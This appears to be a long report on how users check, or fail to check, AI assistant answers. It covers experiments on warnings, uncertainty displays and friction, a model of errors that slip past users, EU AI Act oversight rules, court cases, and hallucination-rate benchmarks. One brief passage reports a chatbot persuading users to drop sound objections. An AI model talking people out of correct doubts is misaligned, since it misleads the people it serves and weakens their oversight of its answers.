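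People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but their advantage over people with no questions could be due to chance. They were also the least likely to reject a sound draft, though this difference wasn't significant either, and the questions didn't noticeably increase their mental effort. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which questions work.

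A second analysis of the same data, adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks, puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order. In that analysis, people who identified assumptions judged the drafts significantly less accurately than people who were given no questions. The exact reversal may mean that accuracy was scored backwards in one of the analyses. Until somebody resolves this, there is little basis for choosing this kind of question over none.

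### Showing how unsure the assistant is

If an assistant could tell users which answers were doubtful, users could focus their checking on those. The wording of the warning seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than impersonal statements of uncertainty did.

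Hedging phrases help only if they appear mainly in wrong answers. If an assistant gave 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and hedged as often as the models Sadi and colleagues tested, a user who checked only the hedged answers would check about nine right ones and five wrong ones. They would accept the other 15 wrong answers. Better models may do better, but a deployer should measure how often its assistant hedges right and wrong answers before telling users to look out for hedges.

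Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer GPT-4o-mini had written beforehand. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no scores. Everyone could open links or search the web, and the researchers logged whether they did.

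Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for people who saw no scores. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe. Opinions of the shading differed sharply, and some participants said it guided them to the parts that needed checking.

People who saw the diagram instead checked less, clicking links about 43% less often and running about 28% fewer searches than people with no scores. They were no more likely to agree with the AI, and they searched more when it was wrong than when it was right, so they seem to have checked more selectively. Their accuracy was 65%, about the same as the 66% for people with no scores, so the checks they skipped apparently wouldn't have improved their accuracy much. The diagram didn't save them a measurable amount of time, and no display significantly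 improved accuracy.

All the participants had a degree and had used a language model before, so the trial provides little evidence about people who might find such a diagram baffling. In interviews and a survey for Augenstein (2026), *When Should I Trust This?*, people understood an AI's confidence in many different ways. In the same research, an experiment with 5,151 people found that confidence and source indicators changed first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Everyday users often never learn this, so their first impression may be the one they act on.

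### Better judges or just more suspicious?

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three interventions and counted both kinds of error. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

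One group of participants saw the plain advice, another saw it with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw advice that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows the results for LSAT questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
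|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving the answer unstated. Both also seem to have increased under-reliance, though the increases were small enough to be due to chance. If the increases were real, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

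Suppose people disagree with the assistant 100 times. If the assistant is wrong in half of those cases, as in the experiment, people would make 45 wrong decisions about whether to follow it with plain advice, 43 with highlighting, and about 40 with the answer left unstated. If it is wrong in only 20, they would make about 38 wrong decisions with plain advice, 46 with highlighting, and 41 with the answer left unstated. In that second case, highlighting does more harm than good, and leaving the answer unstated is slightly worse than plain advice.

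Highlighting or leaving the answer unstated could still be justified when the stakes are high enough. If the assistant is wrong in one disagreement in 20, highlighting is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Leaving the answer unstated is worthwhile only if it does at least about eight times as much. The difference in harm could easily be that large for medical advice, but would not be for restaurant recommendations. This calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate assistant.

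The reminder to verify was the only measure that seemed to reduce both errors. This is surprising, since notices had no effect in Knor and colleagues' experiment or in Liao and Sundar's. The improvement in the balance between the two errors could easily be chance, because it was only just significant (p = 0.04) and Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, some of them overlapping. They also suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. All their participants had to answer first, which is itself a form of forcing, and someone who has already committed to an answer may take a reminder more seriously than someone who asks a chatbot first.

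No measure improved the balance on the jar estimates. In the version that left the answer unstated, people saw a calculation without its final step. This reduced the share who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but raised the share who ignored good advice from 9% to 33%. People also took nearly twice as long to deal with it as with plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

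People were also poor at noticing their mistakes. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. By contrast, pay and feedback together reduced both errors in Shaw and Nave's experiment. However, a deployer can rarely tell users immediately whether an answer was right.

### Links and explanations

Links to sources make checking easier, and explanations give users something to check. Both can also make an answer look better than it is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. Contradictions help users notice errors, but designers can't reasonably add them on purpose, and better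 models will probably produce fewer.

The evidence on sources conflicts. *Just Checking* (2025) reports that Li and Aral found people trusted AI content more when it came with citations, even wrong or invented ones. The conflict probably depends on whether people open the source. Links mainly help the few people who click and read the page, since they can catch errors in the answer, and may make everyone else more comfortable accepting it. Chanda and colleagues' results with physicians suggest that even making people look at the cited passages may not be enough.

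Explanations help when they make checking easy, as the highlighted routes did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. A paragraph of plausible reasoning can take as much effort to check as the question took to answer. For a calculation, a useful explanation would be a short list of inputs that users can compare with their own records. For users who tend to accept answers without checking, making the check easier is more promising than giving them more to read.

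### Teaching people about AI

AI literacy training could teach people to check chatbot answers more often or to check them better. Yazan and colleagues' quiz suggests that knowing more about chatbots helps people check better but not more often. If so, training would mostly help people who already check. But the quiz only compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't teach them anything.

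Letting people look for a chatbot's faults can make them trust it more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. Participants often failed to uncover the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on average, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it most at the start were also less likely to flag problems, so the exercise seems least suited to the trusting users who most need it.

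A better lesson would ensure that learners encounter errors. Older automation experiments offer some support for this, since people who encountered a system's errors in training verified more later. A trial could randomly assign people to such a lesson or to none, then give both groups right and wrong answers several weeks later.

General warnings about AI can make people doubt more than chatbot answers. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that information about generative AI made people believe news less. If they doubt true stories as well as false ones, the warning prevents some errors but causes others.

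### Friction that responds to behaviour

Most of these measures interrupt everyone, including people who already check. Liu and colleagues propose interrupting users only when they behave like the over-reliant participants in their study.

When someone pastes repeatedly, the assistant would highlight names and numbers, look for supporting evidence, and show a confidence level for each. When someone starts prompting after barely looking at the task, it would display an outline and ask them to confirm the goals. If someone keeps switching between the task and the chat, it would invite them to list all their questions at once. For someone who scrolls quickly and edits in large blocks, it would split pasted text into small pieces to check and could slow down the scrolling. When someone keeps sending similar messages, it would point out the repetition, suggest other sources, or ask questions instead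 of giving answers.

The last of these might have helped the participants whom the chatbot talked out of their doubts, because they could have checked those doubts against another source. But the whole scheme is untested, and Liu and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can mean different things in different users.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 20 of 100 users are over-relying on the chatbot, and a trigger interrupts 14 of them but also 24 of the other 80. Of the 38 people interrupted, 24 would not be over-relying, and they might learn to dismiss the interruptions. A trial would need to count these unnecessary interruptions and any right answers that users abandoned, as well as the errors they caught.

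### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on over-reliance | Cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and source labels | Usually little or none; a reminder to verify may have helped on LSAT questions | Very little effort; users may learn to ignore them | Mainly people who already have doubts |
| Checking button | Less belief in wrong answers among people who clicked | An extra step; effect on right answers unknown | About half of users if optional, potentially everyone if compulsory |
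| Less conversational style | Wrong answers seemed less credible | Probably less agreement with right answers too | Potentially accepters, since it takes no effort |
| Deciding, clicking or waiting first | Fell from 64% to 48% in one experiment; no benefit in another | Somewhat worse results when the AI was right; users liked it less | Less reliable for people low in need for cognition |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Unclear, because two analyses conflict | No noticeable extra mental effort | Unknown |
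| Stated uncertainty | First-person doubt helped; highlighted words helped in one experiment but not in another | Highlighting may lead people to reject more right answers | Probably people who understand what the scores mean |
| Leaving the answer unstated | Fell from 56% to 37% on LSAT questions | More time, and probably more rejection of right answers | Unknown |
| Links and explanations | Helpful when they make checking easy; otherwise they can increase it | False reassurance | Mainly people who open and read them |
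| AI literacy training | Unclear | Time; possibly more trust in AI or less belief in news | Possibly people who already check |
| Friction triggered by behaviour | Untested | Would interrupt some careful users | Intended for accepters |

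## Can a deployer count on users to catch mistakes?

Users catch some of an assistant's mistakes, but a deployer shouldn't assume they catch enough to make an unreliable assistant safe. When many users never check answers, most uncaught errors reach those users, who are also the least likely to complain. European law will require human oversight of some assistants from December 2027 at the earliest, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch.

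### The argument from user review

The argument is that an assistant can be safe to deploy even if it is sometimes wrong, because users review its answers. It rests on five premises:

1. Users check the answers that matter before they use them.
2. A check usually exposes an error if there is one.
3. Users who find an error reject or correct the answer in time.
4. The remaining errors do little harm, or harm only people who knowingly took the risk.
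5. The deployer hears about errors and fixes their causes.

People check chatbot answers more when the stakes are high, but they have to choose what to check without knowing which answers are wrong. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' quiz checked right and wrong answers about equally often, and people new to a subject may not check at all.

Users' checks catch some errors and miss others, depending on the error and on where the user looks. A lawyer can quickly find out that a cited case doesn't exist, but a web search won't expose a mistake that also appears on the websites it finds. Sometimes the user has no independent source to check. A customer who asks a bank's assistant about the bank's fees can only compare the answer with other information from the bank.

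Users don't always act on the mistakes they notice. Six of the 16 academic researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study raised sound objections, but the chatbot persuaded them to drop those objections. When an agent does something irreversible, the user may notice only afterwards.

The errors that users miss are tolerable in film recommendations. The case for tolerating them is much less convincing for medicines or contracts, because users rarely know how often an assistant is wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is actually 2% hasn't knowingly accepted the higher risk. The loss also often falls on somebody else, such as a patient, a client or an employer.

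Complaints are a poor guide to how many errors users receive, because people who don't notice an error can't report it.

Users can miss many errors even when each step of checking looks reliable. Suppose they check 80% of the important answers, catch 80% of the errors in the answers they check, and act on 90% of the errors they catch. They would stop only about 58% of the errors in important answers.

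### How many errors get through

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real assistant. An assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 2%, or 20,000, are wrong. Half the users always check and catch 70% of the errors, and the other half never check. Both halves ask the same number of questions, so each receives 10,000 wrong answers. The verifiers catch 7,000 of theirs and miss 3,000, while the accepters catch none. The number of errors that get through is

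answers × error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

or 1,000,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 13,000. The accepters bear 10,000 of these, or 77%.

The table shows how the errors that get through would change if the deployer improved one thing at a time. The columns follow the same two halves of the users, even where their habits change.

| | Original verifiers | Original accepters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
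| Starting point | 3,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Catch rate rises to 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Half the accepters start checking | 3,000 | 6,500 | 9,500 |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 1,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Everyone checks half their answers | 6,500 | 6,500 | 13,000 |

Better checking tools don't help people who don't use them. Even if verifiers caught every error, 10,000 would still get through. Halving the error rate helps both groups. Even if every verifier then stopped checking, 10,000 errors would get through instead of 13,000. But if the error rate fell only to 1.5% and everyone stopped checking, 15,000 errors would get through, more than before. The original amount of checking prevents as many errors as cutting the error rate from 2% to 1.3% would with no checking.

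The first and last rows of the table have the same average rate of checking and the same total number of uncaught errors, but the errors are spread differently among users. Suppose each user asks 100 questions. If everyone checks a random half of their answers, each person lets through 1.3 errors on average. If half the users check everything and half check nothing, the verifiers let through 0.6 errors on average and the accepters let through 2. About 32% of the accepters would let through three or more errors, compared with 2% of the verifiers and 14% of users who check half their answers. This matters where errors accumulate, as they might for someone who manages a long illness with an assistant's help. A deployer who knows only that users check 50% of answers can't tell how the errors are spread.

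Accepters may also ask more questions than verifiers. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more consulted their assistant more often. If accepters received 60% of the answers in the example, the total would rise from 13,000 to 14,400.

Selective checking lets fewer serious errors through. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 errors could do serious harm. If users checked these answers no more often than others, 130 of the serious errors would get through. If they recognised the high stakes and checked 90% of these answers, 74 would get through. Whether 74 is acceptable depends on what those errors would do to people, which the percentages don't measure.

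### Why complaints understate what accepters receive

To learn how often its assistant is wrong, a deployer will naturally look at complaints and error reports. Most of these probably come from users who check answers, since people have to notice an error before they can report it. This inference from how reporting works would be worth testing.

Suppose verifiers report one in 50 of the errors they catch and accepters report none. The deployer receives 140 reports. Even if it knew the reporting rate, it could only work out that users had caught 7,000 errors. The reports would include none of the 13,000 errors that got through.

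Complaints can also fall while more errors get through. If half the verifiers stopped checking, complaints would fall from 140 to 70, while the errors that got through would rise from 13,000 to 16,500. A manager who watched only complaints would think the assistant had improved.

The reports would also be a biased sample of errors, because users are more likely to report a dead link or an invented reference than a subtly wrong summary. If a deployer fixes what users report, it will remove the errors that are easiest to notice, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that checks tend to miss.

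Users who accept an answer without checking it discover some errors later, for example when a program crashes or a tax office rejects a form. These complaints are valuable because they concern errors the users initially missed. The bias in complaints should therefore be smaller for code than for history or general health advice, where a wrong answer may never cause a visible failure. Some complaints will be about correct answers, so the deployer has to check the complaints too.

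### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act and postponed its rules on human oversight. The articles in the table appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

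| Article | Main duty | Which assistants | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | All | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Providers design systems that people can oversee effectively | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers assign competent overseers and monitor the system | High-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
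| 50(1), disclosure | Providers ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | All that interact directly with people, with a policing exception | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

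Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name, to make it possible for overseers to understand a high-risk system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too heavily. That awareness may not be enough to prevent mistakes, since planted errors lowered the scores even of the AI-trained physicians in the trial in Pakistan.

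Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. The article sets no such procedure for chat assistants.

Article 26 covers deployers, a term the Act defines more narrowly than writers on AI often do. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A company whose recruiters use an assistant is a deployer, but someone using a chatbot for help at home is not. A company that sells an assistant under its own name is a provider.

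Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that relied on complaints for this monitoring could easily miss such a danger.

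Article 4 applies to all assistants, but it covers only staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf, so a shop has no duty under this article to educate the customers who use its chatbot. Before the amendment, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council say in the amending law that the stricter duty didn't suit all organisations and burdened smaller ones in particular.

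The change may make little difference to how often people check, since people in Yazan and colleagues' quiz who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often.

Article 50 requires disclosure that the user is dealing with AI, but not a warning that the AI may be wrong. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

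### Which chat assistants count as high-risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk category depends on its intended purpose, not on how often it is wrong or how much its users rely on it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An assistant sold for one of these purposes would generally be high-risk, but one that suggests recipes would not.

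General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of purposes and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes them, for example with a video of a manager using the assistant to rank job applicants.

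The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless their providers clearly and coherently exclude those purposes. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the oversight rules could apply to many general assistants. But the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

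Providers also can't avoid the high-risk category by saying that users review the output. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to make human oversight effective just by promising that someone would review the output.

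The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Technical standards could help providers show that their oversight measures are good enough, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

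### What a notice does for safety and liability

Many chat assistants display a short notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is weak as a safety measure because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so users can't tell from it which ones to check. It also leaves users to decide what is important, usually without including how often the assistant is wrong.

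In experiments, such notices have usually had little or no effect. If a notice persuaded accepters in the worked example to check 5% of their answers, and they caught errors as well as verifiers do, it would stop 350 of the 13,000 errors. That is enough to justify adding a line of text, but it doesn't make the assistant safe.

A notice may do more for a company's legal position, but it does not reliably protect the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. In effect, it rejected the argument that a company can rely on users to catch errors in what it tells them about its own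 terms.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. But the journalist had also checked the claim and found that it was false, so the decision is weaker guidance for a case in which somebody believes a wrong answer and acts on it.

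Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and the outcome will depend on the country, the kind of harm and what the company promised. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, for example, covers software and doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability to injured people by contract. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a missed discount, and it is unclear how far it covers harm from wrong information. A deployer that displays a notice should still make the assistant accurate, especially about the company's own products and prices.

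### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that such policies have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Second, because policymakers assume that people can, the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm.

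Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence.

Imperfect checking by users is better than none, but a deployer that overestimates it may launch an assistant that should have stayed off the market. In the worked example, verifiers stop 7,000 of the 20,000 errors. Suppose the deployer would launch the assistant only if no more than 5,000 errors got through. If it assumes that users stop 90% of all errors, it expects 2,000 to get through and goes ahead, but 13,000 actually do.

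Defenders of oversight can also argue that much of the evidence comes from badly designed oversight, in which people lacked time, training or a good way to check. Articles 14 and 26 are meant to provide better conditions. The argument has some merit, since better design reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but much of the problem remained. Oversight therefore needs to be tested again under better conditions before anyone assumes that it works.

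Another defence of human oversight is that it does more than catch errors. People affected by a decision may want someone who can listen to them, give reasons and take responsibility. These are good reasons to keep a person involved in decisions about benefits or jobs, but they aren't evidence that the assistant is safe. An overseer who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching protects the vendor more than the public.

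Green's argument also applies less directly to chat assistants than to government algorithms. People who use a chatbot for themselves have usually chosen it and have their own reasons to check its answers, whereas someone whose benefits are decided by an official using an algorithm has no such choice. This strengthens the case for user review when people ask about matters that affect only them and can easily look up the answer, but not when a professional uses the assistant on someone else's behalf.

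The AI Act partly meets Green's demands. Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate they are, and some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using one. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, but the relevant article doesn't require evidence that they catch errors. Regulators could still ask for such evidence, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems "effectively".

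### What to measure before relying on user review

A deployer needs its own figures, because error rates and checking habits differ so much between tasks. The most useful ones are these:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, by task and severity | Experts grade a random sample of answers | Complaints |
| Share of answers checked, and how it varies between users | Records of what consenting users open, run or compare | Surveys, clicks alone, or one overall average |
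| Catch rate, by kind of error | Planted errors | Users' confidence in their checking |
| Right answers rejected | Right answers in the same test | The override rate |
| Errors stopped in time | What users finally send, sign or run | Objections in the chat |
| Share of errors reported | Reports of the planted errors | Total number of complaints |

These measurements take a fair amount of work. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, experts would have to grade roughly 3,000 answers. To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within five points, a deployer would need about 320 errors in answers that users had checked. If users check half the answers, getting that many at that 2% error rate would take about 32,000 ordinary answers. Planting errors would be far more efficient, since about 650 planted errors would be enough.

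Planted errors could do harm, so users should consent to the test and the deployer should correct each error before anyone relies on it. People who know about a test may check more carefully than usual, so the result may overstate how well they normally catch mistakes. The deployer should repeat the test after a major update, because users may check a better assistant less and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

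A deployer can use these figures to work out the highest error rate it can allow, given the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose it can tolerate one uncaught error in every 1,000 answers. If its users stop 35% of errors, as in the worked example, the assistant can be wrong in about 0.15% of answers. For users who never check, the limit is 0.1%, however carefully everyone else checks.

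## Should an assistant treat verifiers and accepters differently?

An assistant should give verifiers and accepters the same facts and state the same confidence in them, because it can't reliably tell the two apart and accepters rely on the answer alone. Developers can have the assistant write every answer as if nobody will check it, adapt to signs of how each user behaves, or let users choose how much help they get with checking. The first policy is the best default, and the other two can add to it but not replace it.

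### Writing every answer as if nobody will check it

Under this policy, the assistant words each answer to show how likely it is to be right, and declines to guess when it would probably be wrong.

Wording is calibrated when the answers an assistant calls 80% certain turn out right 80% of the time. An assistant that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says "I'm about 80% sure" every time is calibrated, but its users can't tell which 20 answers to doubt. If it instead said it was 96% sure of half its answers and 64% sure of the rest, and both figures were accurate, it would still get 80 right, but 18 of the 20 errors would be among the answers it marked 64%. Trials of stated uncertainty have had mixed results, so stating uncertainty this way is a reasonable aim but not a proven protection.

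Whether an assistant should answer depends on whether the user will check the answer. Suppose acting on a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. An answer is then worth giving to an accepter only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. A verifier who catches 70% of errors suffers only 30% of the harm, so the threshold falls to about 55%. An assistant that declines whenever it is less than 80% sure therefore withholds some answers that verifiers could use. It can avoid much of this loss by offering a doubtful answer as something to check, along with the source that would settle it.

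### How often current models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. To measure this, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it launched. Unlike tests that reward guessing, it subtracts wrong answers from right ones and has no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

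wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

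The rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers users would receive, because that also depends on how much a model knows. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

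Claude Fable 5.2 answered wrongly, rather than declining, on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. That share was higher than Opus 5.5's, but Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers overall because it got more questions right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless.

Compared with Argon, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. For an accepter, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A verifier who catches 70% of errors would miss only three of the 10 extra errors, so the harm would have to be more than about 10 times the good. An accepter with a medical question might therefore be better off with Argon, while a verifier with a history question would probably prefer Fable 5.2.

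The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures greatly overstate how often people encounter errors in everyday use. An assistant that searches the web could also do better than one that relies on recall. The test has no category for wrong guesses that the model marks as doubtful, which are less dangerous than confident ones.

Developers can make models guess less without making them less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a deployer should check it after each update. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium.

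### Adapting to how a user behaves

An assistant could show its warnings and checking tools only to people who seem not to check its answers. The behavioural signs that Liu and colleagues found are too weak to classify individuals, and even a much better detector would often be wrong about the people it flagged.

Suppose 30 of 100 users are accepters and a detector classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would identify 24 accepters, miss the other 6, and mislabel 14 of the 70 verifiers as accepters.

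| | Flagged as accepters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepters | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Verifiers | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| All users | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Suppose 30 of 100 users are accepters, and a detector classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would flag 38 people as accepters and be right about only 24 of them, or 63%, because it would also flag 14 of the 70 verifiers. If only 10% of users were accepters, the share of correct flags would fall to 31%. For 90% of flags to be correct when 30% of users are accepters, the detector would have to be right more than 95% of the time for both groups.

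Whether those mistakes matter depends on what the assistant does when it flags a user. Suppose it adds a ten-second step to each answer, and this halves the errors that accepters let through but doesn't help verifiers. Suppose also that each user asks 100 questions and gets two wrong answers. Adding the step for the 38 flagged users would prevent 24 errors and take them about 10.6 hours in total, or 26 minutes per error. At $30 an hour, that is about $13 per error prevented. Extending the step to the other 62 users would prevent only six more errors, at about $86 each.

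In this example, the detector is useful only if an error costs between $13 and $86. Below that range, the step isn't worth adding for anyone, and above it, everyone should get the step. Real costs would differ, but for serious errors it will often be better to protect everyone than to guess who needs protection.

A developer should be especially wary of using a detector to remove protection. If the assistant dropped its caveats for unflagged users, the six accepters among them would be worse off than with no detector.

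The same person may accept film trivia without checking it and verify every figure in a tax return, so it makes more sense for an assistant to adapt to the question than to the person. It could give anyone who asks about a drug dose a link to the official dosing table and a short list of the weights and units to compare, without predicting whether they will check the answer.

### Privacy, paternalism and unequal service

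To adapt to individuals, an assistant has to monitor their behavior, which might mean recording what they paste, how long they pause and which links they open. A record of who rarely checks answers would be valuable to sellers looking for easy customers, and an employer might use it to judge staff. Building such a record would probably count as profiling under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

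A developer could reduce this risk by analysing behaviour on the user's own device, deleting the result after each session and telling users about the analysis. That answers much of the privacy objection, but a detector limited to data from one session will misclassify more people.

Another objection is that adults are entitled to decide for themselves how much to check. An accepter may have weighed the risk and concluded that checking isn't worth the time, and an assistant that slows them down overrules that decision. This is a strong objection to compulsory delays when the user alone bears the loss, but it is weaker when a patient or client would suffer from the mistake. It is also a weak objection to stating uncertainty, because people need to know how doubtful an answer is to decide whether to check it.

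Different treatment can be unfair as well. A detector that reads mouse movements and pasting could easily misjudge people who dictate or use a screen reader, and its average accuracy could hide this. If it wrongly flagged 60% of verifiers in a group that made up a fifth of all verifiers, and 10% of the rest, its overall false alarm rate would still be 20%.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that treating everyone identically already has unequal results, since accepters are affected by most of the errors that go uncaught. This is a good reason to give some people extra help, but it doesn't justify giving anyone less accurate facts or more confident guesses. A developer would also still have to test the detector separately for each group it might misclassify.

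### Letting users choose

The assistant could let users choose between a short answer, an answer with the relevant passage from each source, and a mode in which the user answers first. It then wouldn't have to infer whether they verify or accept answers. Users also know things about their situation that a detector can't pick up, such as whether a colleague will review the work.

People who don't expect errors have little reason to turn on an optional tool for finding them. In Liao and Sundar's study, only about half of participants clicked the optional checking button. Fewer would probably use an option in a settings menu, so most accepters would still get the default.

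Letting users choose with each answer is better than a permanent setting, because the same person may want a quick reply about a recipe and a careful one about a contract. Choosing a shorter answer should not make it sound more certain. If a request for brevity turns "Probably 1987" into "1987", the answer is barely shorter and an accepter loses important information.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

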